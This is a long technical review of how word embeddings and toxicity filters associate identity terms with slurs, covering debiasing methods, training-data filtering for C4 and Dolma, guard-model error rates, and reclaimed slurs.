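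Researchers trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences by American Reddit users, and the vectors produced analogies linking "jew" to "greedy" and "muslim" to "uneducated". To measure the effect of debiasing, they averaged the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between words for groups and words that should be unrelated to those groups. A value of 1 means no similarity on average.

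| | Before | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

All six changes were in the right direction and statistically significant. However, an average distance doesn't show whether a single insult lies very close to an identity term.

The debiased vectors remained useful for three standard tasks, including labelling parts of speech and finding names, where F1 changed by between −0.035 and +0.015. None of these tasks involved detecting abuse. Manzini and colleagues caution that their word lists reflect American stereotypes and may not suit other countries.

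### ConceptNet Numberbatch

The ConceptNet project publishes a set of ready-made word vectors called Numberbatch. Since April 2017, its build program has included a debiasing step that extends the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues to several forms of prejudice at once. Speer tested these vectors in the ConceptNet tutorial, using the same sentiment classifier that had rated Mexican food below Italian food. F, which measures how much the scores of first names differ between ethnic groups, fell from 13.0 with GloVe to 3.8 with Numberbatch. Accuracy on positive and negative words rose from 95.0% to 97.5%.

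Some bias remained, since chance alone would produce an F of 3.8 or higher only about once in 85 tries. Assuming Numberbatch has vectors for all 153 names, the list a name came from explained about 7% of the variation in scores, down from 21%.

Speer concluded that "there is no trade-off" and that data can be better because it is less racist. The test does not quite support this, because Numberbatch also draws on ConceptNet's database of facts about words, which could raise accuracy by itself and may have reduced the bias too. The two classifiers were not tested on exactly the same words, since the program drops words that an embedding lacks. Comparing Numberbatch with and without its debiasing step would show how debiasing itself affects accuracy. The result does show that a developer could get less biased and more accurate vectors by downloading a different file.

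Speer was more cautious in the later post for Luminoso, worrying that the tutorial's ending was too satisfying. The post calls the term "de-biasing" "somewhat overpromising", because no algorithm can turn flawed human text into something objective and fair. The method can undo some known effects, so that the vectors are no longer such an obvious source of prejudice. Luminoso says its correction also covers the pornographic associations of ordinary words that refer to people, but the post gives no measurements of this.

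The release notes for the 2019 version of Numberbatch, also from ConceptNet, concede that debiasing is insufficient but argue that this is no reason to skip it. They cite the good results in Sweeney and Najafian's comparison but still tell developers to test the outputs of their own systems.

### Bias that remains among the neighbours

After hard debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "woman" than to "man", but is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that a program can use such neighbours to recover most of the bias. They tested the hard-debiased Google News vectors and GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in the last number of each vector so that users can discard that number. For each embedding, they took the words most biased towards either gender before debiasing, excluding words such as "mother"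 that are gendered by definition.

| | word2vec, original | word2vec, debiased | GloVe, original | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two automatic clusters match gender (1,000 words) | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| A classifier predicts the gender of new words (4,000 words) | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation between a word's original bias and the share of its neighbours that leaned male | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

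The classifier in the second row was trained on only 1,000 words. Guessing would score about 50% in the first two rows, so most of the information about gender remained after debiasing.

Subtracting the gender direction hardly changes the similarity between two typical occupation words, so words that were neighbours because of a shared stereotype remain neighbours. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured the cosine between each of 327 occupations and the gender direction, and the average size was 0.08. For two occupations with that cosine, the gender direction contributes only about 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to their similarity. Some pairs do change a lot, however, and removing the gender direction reduced the similarity of "receptionist" and "softball" by 67%.

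Gonen and Goldberg argue that the remaining clusters matter more than closeness to "he" or "she". For example, a program that screens job applications could learn from past decisions to prefer one cluster of words over the other without using an explicitly gendered word. Manzini and colleagues found the same clustering for race and religion after debiasing, although removing more directions weakened it.

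### Removing direction after direction

If gender is spread over many directions, a program can look for them one at a time. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, did this with a method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Label words as male-leaning, female-leaning or neutral, and train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the vectors.
2. Subtract from every vector its projection on the directions that the classifier uses. The classifier then gets no information from the vectors.
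3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors, which has to find other directions, and remove those too.
4. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

After 35 rounds of debiasing on GloVe vectors, with 7,500 words for each label, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. The clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found also disappeared. Ten rounds using directions learned from data reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions chosen by hand, using pairs such as "she" and "he", reduced it only to 80.7%.

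However, the guarantee covers only linear classifiers. A small neural network could still recover the gender of 85.0% of the words. The neighbours also kept much of their bias. For a list of professions, the correlation between a word's original bias and the bias of its 100 nearest neighbours fell from 0.852 to 0.734. Gonen and Goldberg had found a fall from 0.747 to 0.606 with hard debiasing, so the extra rounds don't seem to have helped with neighbours, though the two studies used different embeddings. Some of the remaining correlation isn't prejudice, because a word like "chemist" will stay near other scientific words, many of which originally leaned male.

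The method did little damage to ordinary meaning. On a standard test, the correlation with human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489. The damage to classifiers varied. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a network to recognise happy and sad tweets, then applied the method to its internal vectors to remove information about whether a writer used African-American English. They varied how closely dialect and mood went together in the data. The gap is the difference between the two dialects in the share of tweets that the network classified correctly.

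| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Some of the lost accuracy was probably not worth keeping. Before the correction, accuracy rose with the skew, which suggests that the network was using dialect as a proxy for mood.

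Later methods are designed to alter the vectors less or remove more information from them. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of projection do, and changes fewer nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words, although the 35 rounds gave better WEAT scores. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifier with a neural network to remove information that a linear classifier cannot find.

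### Moving identity terms away from slurs

Applying these methods to slurs raises a problem that does not arise with gender stereotypes. "Nurse" does not have to be near "woman", but a slur for gay people is similar to "gay" partly because both words refer to the same people. Suppose the first number in a vector represents the group and the second represents contempt, with an identity term at (4, 1) and a slur at (4, 3).

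| Vectors from which contempt is subtracted | Identity term | Slur | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (4, 1) | (4, 3) | 0.92 |
| identity term only | (4, 0) | (4, 3) | 0.80 |
| both | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 1.00 |

Neutralising the whole vocabulary would bring slurs closer to the identity terms, because a slur with its contempt removed is just another name for the group, as Hahn and colleagues found with German insults. Neutralising only the identity term helps, but a filter with a threshold of 0.75 would still flag it. To get below the threshold, a developer would have to remove part of the identity term's meaning.

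A trained classifier is more flexible, since it can learn to respond to contempt and ignore which group is mentioned. Developers can also leave the vectors alone and correct the output. In the tutorial, Speer suggests having a person read the scores a program infers for words and set the wrong ones to zero. This is extra work, but it makes someone look at what the program has learned.

### Offensive association after gender debiasing

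Elsafoury and colleagues applied their measure of closeness to the average swear word to three embeddings that other researchers had debiased for gender. These were the hard-debiased version of word2vec and two edited versions of GloVe-Wikipedia, P-DeSIP and U-DeSIP.

| Embedding | Women | Men | LGBTQ | Non-white | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.293 | 0.209 | 0.475 | 0.456 | 0.390 |
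| word2vec, hard-debiased | 0.205 | 0.204 | 0.446 | 0.471 | 0.420 |
| GloVe-Wikipedia | 0.435 | 0.347 | 0.669 | 0.234 | 0.169 |
| P-DeSIP | 0.266 | 0.220 | 0.615 | 0.354 | 0.314 |
| U-DeSIP | 0.266 | 0.220 | 0.616 | 0.343 | 0.299 |

In word2vec, hard debiasing reduced the score for women from 0.293 to 0.205 and almost eliminated the difference between women and men. The method more or less guarantees that the difference will almost disappear, because the two word lists consist of natural pairs, such as "wife" and "husband". If the program equalises the pairs and neutralises the swear words, both members of a pair must get the same score.

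The scores for non-white ethnicities rose, from 0.456 to 0.471 in word2vec and from 0.234 to about 0.35 in GloVe. Elsafoury and colleagues conclude that debiasing for one group may increase bias against others. This is possible, but the scores are weak evidence for it because they are rescaled within each embedding. For example, if the raw similarities range from 0.10 to 0.50, an ethnic term with a similarity of 0.28 scores 0.45. If debiasing lowers only the highest similarity, to 0.48, the term's score rises to 0.47 even though its raw similarity is still 0.28.

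The scores for white ethnicities also rose, and by more, so the difference between non-white and white ethnicities shrank in all three debiased embeddings. In word2vec, it fell from 0.066 to 0.051. It is safer to conclude that gender debiasing did little for the other groups. LGBTQ people still had the highest score of the three marginalised groups in both edited versions of GloVe.

### Overlapping identities

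Stereotypes about black women may differ from those about black people or women in general. In *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias*, Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested debiasing on such combined identities. They created more than 1,600 of them, either by adding a vector for gender to a vector for race or by joining the two end to end.

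They used two general directions from social psychology, warmth and competence, instead of a separate direction for each group. The warmth direction comes from 15 pairs such as "genuine" and "fake", and the competence direction from pairs such as "able" and "unable". They compared three ways of removing these directions from word2vec, GloVe and Numberbatch. One subtracts each vector's projection onto the direction, one subtracts only part of that projection, and the simplest subtracts the same vector from every word's vector.

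To check whether the vectors kept their meaning, Kocadag and colleagues ranked the identities by similarity to words such as "friendly" and "unintelligent" before and after debiasing. The correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.997 for combined identities in every configuration. They regard this as a success, but one would also expect it if the stereotypes had survived. An identity that was unusually close to "unintelligent" before debiasing must have stayed near the top of that ranking.

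The study also tested analogies, and accuracy for the combined identities was only 2% to 14%. These scores are hard to interpret because the program paired identities at random and the study reports no scores for the combined identities before debiasing. The study did not test a classifier, and none of its measures involves offensive words, so it provides little evidence about filters.

### Debiased vectors in classifiers

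Elsafoury and colleagues also used the three debiased embeddings for hate speech detection, with the same four datasets and two networks as before. F1 was lower than with the original vectors in 18 of 24 comparisons, but the average loss was less than 0.01. The largest losses were on sexist tweets with the simpler network (0.02 to 0.05). On those tweets, the network that reads words in order lost almost nothing, and gained slightly with two of the embeddings. Debiasing therefore seems to reduce detection performance only slightly, though we can't tell from F1 whether it protected any harmless comments.

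Park and colleagues did measure errors by gender, and debiased vectors alone slightly widened the false positive gap between sentences about men and sentences about women. The results for false negatives, in percentage points, are a little more favourable:

| Network | No correction | Debiased vectors | Swapped tweets added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 30.5 | 33.3 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| GRU | 30.1 | 27.4 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
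| GRU with attention | 31.5 | 29.1 | 11.4 | 6.7 |

Again, the labelled tweets mattered far more than the vectors. Correcting both reduced the GRU's false negative gap by 98% and its false positive gap by 89%, while its AUC on the original tweets fell only from 0.887 to 0.873.

Park and colleagues also trained each network on the larger, less biased collection of abusive tweets before training it on the sexist ones. Combined with the other two corrections, this raised the attention network's AUC on artificial sentences from 0.631 to 0.912 but lowered its AUC on the original tweets from 0.890 to 0.855. The artificial sentences mention men and women equally often, so the network had become much better at recognising abuse regardless of the gender of the person mentioned.

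An experiment on a different task suggests why debiased vectors may do so little alone. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, trained a network to identify people's occupations from 397,340 short biographies. They compared four versions of the input:

- **Original:** ordinary GloVe vectors.
- **Scrubbed:** the same vectors, but with words such as "she" and "Mr." removed from the biographies.
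- **Debiased:** hard-debiased vectors, in which gendered words keep their gender.
- **Strongly debiased:** vectors in which every word loses its gender, so that "he" and "she" become identical.

The gap in the table is the difference between how often the network correctly recognised women's occupations and men's, averaged over 28 occupations. The last column shows how often a second classifier could work out a person's gender from the network's internal vectors.

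| Version | Accuracy | Gap (percentage points) | Gender recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 9.1 | 86% |
| Scrubbed | 80.4% | 7.0 | 68% |
| Debiased | 80.7% | 11.9 | 88% |
| Strongly debiased | 81.7% | 6.9 | 66% |

Ordinary hard debiasing widened the gap. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in the original vectors their small, haphazard gender components partly obscure the signal from "he" and "she". Hard debiasing removes this noise but leaves the signal, so the network can recognise a person's gender more easily. Strong debiasing removes the signal too, with almost no loss of accuracy. Both of its steps were necessary, since removing the gender direction without equalising the pairs gave a gap of 10.3 points.

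The same could happen in abuse detection. If a network has learned from skewed labels to flag sentences about women too readily as abusive, debiased vectors would make those sentences easier for it to identify. Adding the gender-swapped tweets stops gender from predicting the label, which would explain why debiased vectors then helped Park and colleagues.

Prost and colleagues did not test strong debiasing on abusive text. It may harm performance more there than in classifying occupations, because detecting an attack can require information about its target, while gender is seldom needed to identify an occupation. Liu and Avci's filter missed more abuse when they replaced all identity terms with one token. Strong debiasing is less drastic because "she" loses only its gender information, but it also makes some identity terms indistinguishable.

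### Deleting slurs from the vocabulary

The quickest way to remove slurs from a neighbour list is to delete their rows from the table of vectors. This leaves the other rows unchanged, so "gay" keeps the same vector and a trained classifier gives it the same score.

The classifier trained on one slur and "teapot" shows what this does to a filter. It gave the slur a score of 1 and the identity term about 0.33. Consider two comments of three words each, in which the other two words score 0, and a cut-off of 0.1:

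| | Comment with the slur | Comment with the identity term |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.33, flagged | 0.11, flagged |
| After deletion | 0, missed | 0.11, flagged |

The filter now misses the abusive comment and still flags the harmless one. Training the classifier after the deletion may not help. If abusive comments in the training data often contain both a slur and an identity term, a classifier that has no vector for the slur may give more weight to the identity term.

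Deletion also makes the problem harder to detect. Anyone who checks the nearest neighbours of "gay" will find a list without the offensive words, and a measure that relies on vectors for swear words will no longer work. Deletion can be incomplete, because disguised spellings of a deleted word may keep their own vectors, and fastText can rebuild the deleted word's vector from its subword n-grams.

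Hiding offensive words in displayed results is more defensible. A thesaurus or a tool for exploring survey answers can leave its vectors unchanged and not show an obscenity next to "girl". This solves the problem if the only harm is that a user sees the word. Luminoso's products partly fit this case, because customers browse related terms themselves. The company still chose to correct the vectors, since unwanted associations can also affect how its software organises text. Hiding words makes no difference to a filter, because nobody reads its neighbour lists while it is running.

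A filter can keep slurs in its internal vocabulary and hide them in its public interface. Researchers who audit the filter should then have access to the full list.

### Cleaning the training text

Removing offensive material before training can change the vectors of ordinary words, depending on what is removed. If a program deletes only the slurs, the rest of each sentence stays. In the invented table of word counts used to explain PMI, the identity term had the row (1, 0, −1, −1). Deleting the slur's counts and recalculating gives about (1.08, −0.04, −1.00, −1.04). The identity term's vector barely changes because the term still occurs near the same words.

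Deleting whole pages that contain listed words also removes the contexts in which ordinary words appear on those pages. If pornographic pages account for many of the uses of "girl", a crawl without them should produce a different vector for the word. However, a page can be hostile without containing a listed word, and Brunet and colleagues found that articles with none of the words used to measure an association could still strengthen it.

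C4, a widely used collection of web text for training language models, originally left out every document that contained any word from a published list of obscenities. This rule treats an attack the same as a sex education page or a post in which gay people use a reclaimed slur. It could remove some of the friendly contexts that would otherwise move the vector for "gay" farther from those of insults.

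Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested how filtering training text affects the resulting model. Their models, which had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), read words in context, so the results apply to static embeddings only by analogy. The researchers used Perspective to score each document for toxicity in a version of C4 without the word-list filter. They then removed documents above various cut-offs and trained a new model each time. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents. The last column shows the change in average question-answering performance relative to training on the unfiltered text.

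| Documents removed | Text left | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| scores below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7 |
| none | 100% | 0 |
| scores above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| scores above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| scores above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |

They then trained every model further on labelled examples of toxic text and tested how well it recognised such text. The models trained on heavily filtered text did worst, and those trained with the inverse filter did best on every dataset. The labelled examples evidently did not make up for the text missing from earlier training. The advantage of filtering was that the models generated less toxic text.

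The loss of text cannot be the whole explanation. A separate filter for low-quality documents also removed text, yet it improved toxicity detection by about 2%, and performance was still rising when more than half of the collection was gone. Perspective's errors may have contributed. If it gave high scores to harmless documents about minorities, the toxicity filter removed them, and the training data had fewer examples of the difference between mentioning a group and attacking it.

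The effect can be fairly small. In another experiment, Longpre and colleagues removed all books from the Pile. Books made up about 7% of its text and contained an unusual amount of profanity. Models trained on the remaining text produced about 6% less toxicity and were about 1.3% worse at detecting it. Their accuracy on ToxiGen, for example, fell from 90.8% to 90.3%.

A developer can avoid the conflict by using different text for different systems. A chatbot may benefit from a cleaned collection, while Longpre and colleagues recommend the inverse filter for models meant to recognise toxic language. The same reasoning favours keeping abusive text in the corpus when a static embedding will be used in a content filter, and correcting the scores of identity terms afterwards. Social media embeddings have given good results in detecting cyberbullying, which also supports keeping such text.

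## Filters in use, and whether models that read context do better

Developers still build filters on static vectors because such filters need little computation. To classify a sentence of 20 words with vectors of 256 numbers, a program looks up 20 rows in a table and does about 5,000 additions and a few hundred multiplications. A model that reads context does roughly one multiplication per parameter for each word, so even a small model with 100 million parameters does about two billion multiplications for the same sentence. This difference matters a great deal to someone filtering a copy of the web, though hardly at all to a forum with a thousand comments a day.

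Dolma, a collection of three trillion tokens for training language models, started as about 200 terabytes of raw text. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) report in *Dolma* that their software took 122 processor-hours to filter each terabyte in a test. At that rate, one rented machine with 192 virtual processors could filter all the raw text in about five days.

### FastText as a classifier

FastText's text classifier works much like the averaging classifier described earlier, but unless the developer supplies ready-made vectors, it starts with random ones and adjusts them along with the weights, using only the labelled texts. If swear words end up near "gay" in such a classifier, the cause is the labels, not the contexts in which "gay" appears on the web. The developer can also give the classifier a vector for each pair of adjacent words, which adds a little context because "gay bar"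 can then score differently from "gay" and "bar" separately. Otherwise, the classifier ignores word order.

Soldaini and colleagues trained two fastText classifiers for Dolma, one for hate and one for sexual and similar material. They used labelled comments from Wikipedia talk pages, taken from a public competition run by Jigsaw. Dixon and colleagues found that most comments containing "gay" in a similar set were toxic, so the hate classifier could have learned the same association without a pretrained embedding.

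The program scores each sentence of a web page and deletes those above a cut-off. Soldaini and colleagues compared two cut-offs. At 0.4, the classifiers removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, and at 0.0004 they removed 29.1% to 34.9%. Test models with 1.2 billion parameters generally did better on tasks such as common-sense reasoning after training on the more heavily filtered text. Soldaini and colleagues still chose 0.4 because the lower cut-off would have left too little text, but they planned to filter more strictly in future versions.

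An invented example shows why a very low cut-off is risky for identity terms. A probability of 0.0004 corresponds to a score (the logarithm of the odds) of about −7.8. Suppose each ordinary word scores −9 and an identity term scores 6:

- A sentence of ten ordinary words averages −9, a probability of about 0.0001, and stays.
- A sentence of nine ordinary words and the identity term averages (9 × −9 + 6)/10 = −7.5, a probability of about 0.0006, and the program deletes it.

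The program would delete the second sentence even though it estimates the chance of hate at less than one in a thousand. With a cut-off of 0.4, it would keep both sentences. Tests of common-sense reasoning are unlikely to reveal this kind of loss.

### Whose names the filters remove

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on language models and finds that developers disclose less about their filters than they did a few years ago. It lists GPT-4 among the models whose reports do not mention filtering for harmful content. But Soldaini and colleagues, who also read OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-4, found that OpenAI had removed erotic and other prohibited text with word lists and classifiers. The survey may therefore underestimate how common such filters are.

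Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on five samples of about 100,000 English web pages each, all from August 2024. A program found people's names in the text and matched them to Wikidata, a public database of facts, to get each person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here covers people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries, such as African-Americans. The table gives the average number of mentions in a sample and the share that each filter removed.

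| | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions before filtering | 22,185 | 85,276 | 5,292 | 15,272 |
| Word list used for C4 | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Word list based on Hatebase | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check, a free classifier | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
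| Too unlike Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Too unlike pages popular on Reddit | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Dolma's classifier removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate for Western men, and the C4 list at almost twice the rate. But both filters removed so little that women's share of the mentions hardly changed, from 21.5% before filtering to 21.4% after Dolma's classifier and 21.2% after the C4 list. The two filters in the last rows, which keep documents that resemble a trusted source, had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Keeping only pages similar to those popular on Reddit would raise women's share to 24.7%.

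In practice, the toxicity filters probably remove more than these figures suggest. Stranisci and Hardmeier deleted single sentences, while the original C4 rule deleted every page that contained a listed word. They also tested only Dolma's hate classifier, not the one for sexual material. They cite a 2021 study of C4 by Dodge and colleagues that linked the filtering to a loss of words referring to vulnerable groups.

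The experiment did not check whether the deleted sentences were harmless, so these percentages are not error rates. Among Western women, the occupation that the word lists and classifiers removed most often was pornographic actor, and a developer may well want to remove such text. For men, the occupations removed most often were much the same as those mentioned most often. The higher removal rate for women therefore seems to come partly from the amount of pornography on the web, which also put obscene words near "girl" in GloVe.

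The most frequent matches for the word lists suggest many errors. One of the top five for the C4 list is a crude word for the penis that is also a short form of "Richard". The top five for the Hatebase list include "slave", "married to" and "of white". The word "slave" appears throughout histories of slavery, which might explain why the Hatebase list removed mentions of post-colonial people more often than mentions of Western people.

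The classifiers also flagged different sentences. Dolma's classifier and profanity-check removed almost the same share of mentions of Western women (0.9% and 0.89%), but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Perspective flagged far fewer sentences (459, compared with 2,649 for Dolma's classifier), but Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only scores of 0.8 or more, so the lower count does not show that it is more accurate. Perspective's slightly higher rate for Western women amounts to four or five extra mentions per sample, too few to conclude much from.

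The study covers only people famous enough to have an entry in Wikidata, so it does not show how filters treat a sentence containing the word "gay" or "Mexican". Stranisci and Hardmeier name Soldaini and colleagues as an exception among developers for testing their classifier on different dialects of English.

### Errors on harmless slang

The dataset in *SLAyiNG* is better suited to measuring errors, because its annotators judged all 3,405 sentences harmless. The sentences come from film subtitles, podcasts and Reddit, and contain more than 500 slang terms. At a cut-off of 0.5, Dolma's hate classifier flagged 7.81% of the sentences and HateBERT flagged 31.16%. At the cut-off of 0.4 that Soldaini and colleagues chose, Dolma's classifier would flag at least as many.

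The test does not show that reading context makes a filter worse, although HateBERT, which reads context, flagged more of the slang than Dolma's classifier, which does not. The test contains no abusive sentences, so a filter that never flagged anything would make no errors on it. The version of HateBERT tested also specialises in implicit hate, the kind without rude words, and may flag more text of every sort. One could compare the two fairly by raising HateBERT's cut-off until it also flagged 7.81% of the slang, then counting how much real abuse each classifier missed.

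The error rates also depend on the annotators' judgment. Volunteers, most of whom belonged to the communities concerned, checked about 12% of the data. They agreed fairly well with the main annotator about what was harmful (0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but some of the "errors" may still be sentences on which annotators would disagree.

Both classifiers gave their highest scores to sentences with reclaimed slurs, but some sentences without a slur scored just as high. Many of these contained drag slang, such as "throw shade" and "drag family", which came largely from African-American and Latin American communities. One term, which means "very good", is an obscene insult for women with a "y" added. The researchers suspect the classifiers treat it as the insult, but they did not test this.

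The cause would be easier to find in Dolma's classifier than in HateBERT. Dolma's classifier adds a fixed amount to the score for each word, so anyone with the model file could look up how much "shade" contributes. If "shade" never occurred in Jigsaw's labelled comments, its score must come from something else, such as a pretrained vector or, if the developers used subword n-grams, letters it shares with other words. If it occurred mostly in toxic comments, the labels would be the more likely explanation. None of the studies of Dolma's filter discussed here reports such a check.

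*SLAyiNG* also offers some evidence of how a model is affected when its training text contains little of a community's own writing. The researchers measured how well language models trained on 25 different text collections predicted slang. With every collection, the models predicted slang from Black and Latin American communities less well than slang with no particular ethnic origin. Filters may have removed these communities' slang from the training text, or it may simply be rare.

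After further training on the harmless sentences, an existing model, OLMo-1B, showed less bias for every group in a separate test of stereotypes about queer people. Deleting such sentences from training data could therefore do some harm, though the experiment only added text.

### A guard model that looks up and averages

Guard models check the messages that people send to a chatbot, and sometimes its replies. Most read context, but some developers have returned to static vectors for speed. bfuzzy1's *Railz-Micro*, for example, describes a model that classifies a message in less than a millisecond on an ordinary processor. The model looks up a vector for each piece of the message, averages the vectors, and estimates whether the message is harmful, which of nine kinds of harm it involves, and whether it tries to get round a chatbot's safety rules.

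The vectors come from EmbeddingGemma, a Google model that reads context and has about 300 million parameters, rather than from counts of neighbouring words. A program feeds it one vocabulary entry at a time and stores the resulting vectors in a table of about 260,000 rows, after which EmbeddingGemma is no longer needed. The table also has 3,864 entries for words and phrases that matter for safety, partly taken from the list of obscenities that C4 used. For example, "how to prevent" has its own vector, which helps distinguish a question about preventing bomb attacks from one about building a bomb.

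The developer published precision and recall for four test sets that mix harmful and harmless texts. The last column, calculated from those figures, gives the share of harmless texts that the model flagged.

| Test set | Texts | Harmful | Precision | Recall | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | 362 | 37.5% | 35.4% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI-Moderation | 1,680 | 522 | 59.4% | 51.0% | 15.7% |
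| ToxicConversations | 4,000 | 311 | 30.8% | 15.8% | 3.0% |
| Aegis-2.0 | 1,964 | 1,059 | 77.4% | 80.0% | 27.3% |

These false positive rates are much higher than the 0.8% that the developer highlights. That figure comes from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The training data included other requests from OR-Bench, so the model had already seen many examples of this type. The model was also trained on another part of Aegis-2.0, which similarly explains its good precision and recall on that collection.

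Railz-Micro missed 84% of the toxic comments in ToxicConversations, a dataset of online comments. The developer attributes its poor results on informal text to typos, slang and toxicity that depends on context, and recommends using it as a first stage that passes borderline cases to a guard model that reads context. This saves money, but the second stage can only correct errors that had borderline scores in the first, so a toxic comment with a very low score would never reach it.

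The published results do not break down the errors by the group that a text mentions. It is also unknown whether slurs are among the nearest neighbours of identity terms in the table. The vectors come from a model that reads context, but that model also learned from human writing, and when it is given a word alone, it has no sentence to narrow down the meaning.

### Offensive associations in newer models

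Newer embedding models have some of the same sexual associations as GloVe. In *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo repeated much of the analysis by Caliskan and colleagues with models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They gave each model the same 100,000 frequent words, one at a time. They then sorted the 1,000 most frequent words clearly associated with women into 11 groups, which a chatbot named.

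In the models from Google, Microsoft and Cohere, the chatbot named one of the 11 female groups "adult content" or "sexual content". It gave no male group in any of the five models such a name. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for GloVe because the researchers relied on the chatbot's labels. The other two models may also have obscene words scattered among groups with innocent names, such as "slang". Still, the problem evidently persists in newer models. Feeding these models isolated words is artificial, but it is close to how a developer makes a static table like the one in Railz-Micro.

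A test with whole sentences suits context-reading models better. Elsafoury (2023), in *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models*, combined 78 identity terms with 21 pairs of words, one offensive and one pleasant. This gave 1,638 pairs of sentences, such as "You are a dumb Asian" and "You are a friendly Asian". For each sentence, the program hides every word except the offensive or pleasant one in turn and asks the model how likely the hidden word is:

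score = log P(u₁ | other words) + log P(u₂ | other words) + …

Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the words that the two sentences share. The bias measure is the fraction of pairs in which the offensive version scores higher, so a model with no preference would get 0.5. The table lists the result for each marginalised group, followed by that for its comparison group.

| Groups | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
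| Women / men | 0.476 / 0.510 | 0.448 / 0.435 | 0.517 / 0.421 |
| Non-white / white | 0.580 / 0.501 | 0.542 / 0.589 | 0.519 / 0.472 |
| LGBTQ / straight | 0.576 / 0.714 | 0.671 / 0.642 | 0.666 / 0.761 |
| Other religions / Christian | 0.523 / 0.555 | 0.495 / 0.555 | 0.561 / 0.603 |
| Disabled people | 0.682 | 0.666 | 0.539 |

Elsafoury concludes that all three models have an offensive bias. Most of the figures are above 0.5, but this may have little to do with the groups, because the formula also counts "you", "are" and "a", and "you are a" may be a more natural way to begin an insult than a compliment. Comparing two groups is safer, since these words are the same for both. None of the differences between marginalised and comparison groups is statistically significant, and in some cases the comparison group scores higher. Straight people score higher than LGBTQ people in two of the three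 models, as they did in some static embeddings, but their score comes from only two identity terms and 42 pairs of sentences.

Removing the association was no more reliable than in static embeddings. Elsafoury estimated the directions that separate offensive from pleasant words in each model and subtracted them from its internal vectors. This lowered the measure for religion in all three models (from 0.54 to 0.361 in BERT) but raised it for gender in all three (from 0.49 to 0.782 in BERT). The models had hardly favoured offensive sentences about gender before the correction, but clearly did afterwards.

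Elsafoury also compared these scores with the errors the same three models made after training on labelled comments. False positive rates differed by at most 2.1 percentage points between marginalised and comparison groups. Recall differed more, with a gap of 6 to 16 points, depending on the model, between comments about Jewish or Muslim people and comments about Christians. A classifier that reads context can therefore flag harmless comments about two groups at almost the same rate and still be much better at finding abuse of one of them.

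The measure of offensive bias tended to be higher where the gaps in false positives were larger, and Elsafoury takes this as a sign that the bias affects fairness. But the calculation covered only three models and three kinds of group, and Elsafoury acknowledges that the correlations are not statistically significant. The models had also been trained on labelled comments, so skewed labels could have produced the gaps even if the models had no bias before that training.

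### Reclaimed slurs and the missing author

Context helps a model only if the necessary information is in the text. The sentence around "cracker" usually shows whether the writer means a biscuit or an insult. With a reclaimed slur, the reader may also need to know who wrote the sentence and to whom, and a short post often does not reveal this.

In their April 2026 study of reclaimed slurs, Chance and colleagues also tested how much the author matters. They asked the annotators whether a moderation system should report each post, first if the author belonged to the targeted group and then if not. They compared the answers with Perspective's score for attacks on identity:

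difference = average of |share of annotators who would report the post − Perspective's score|

| Slur | If the author belongs to the group | If the author does not |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
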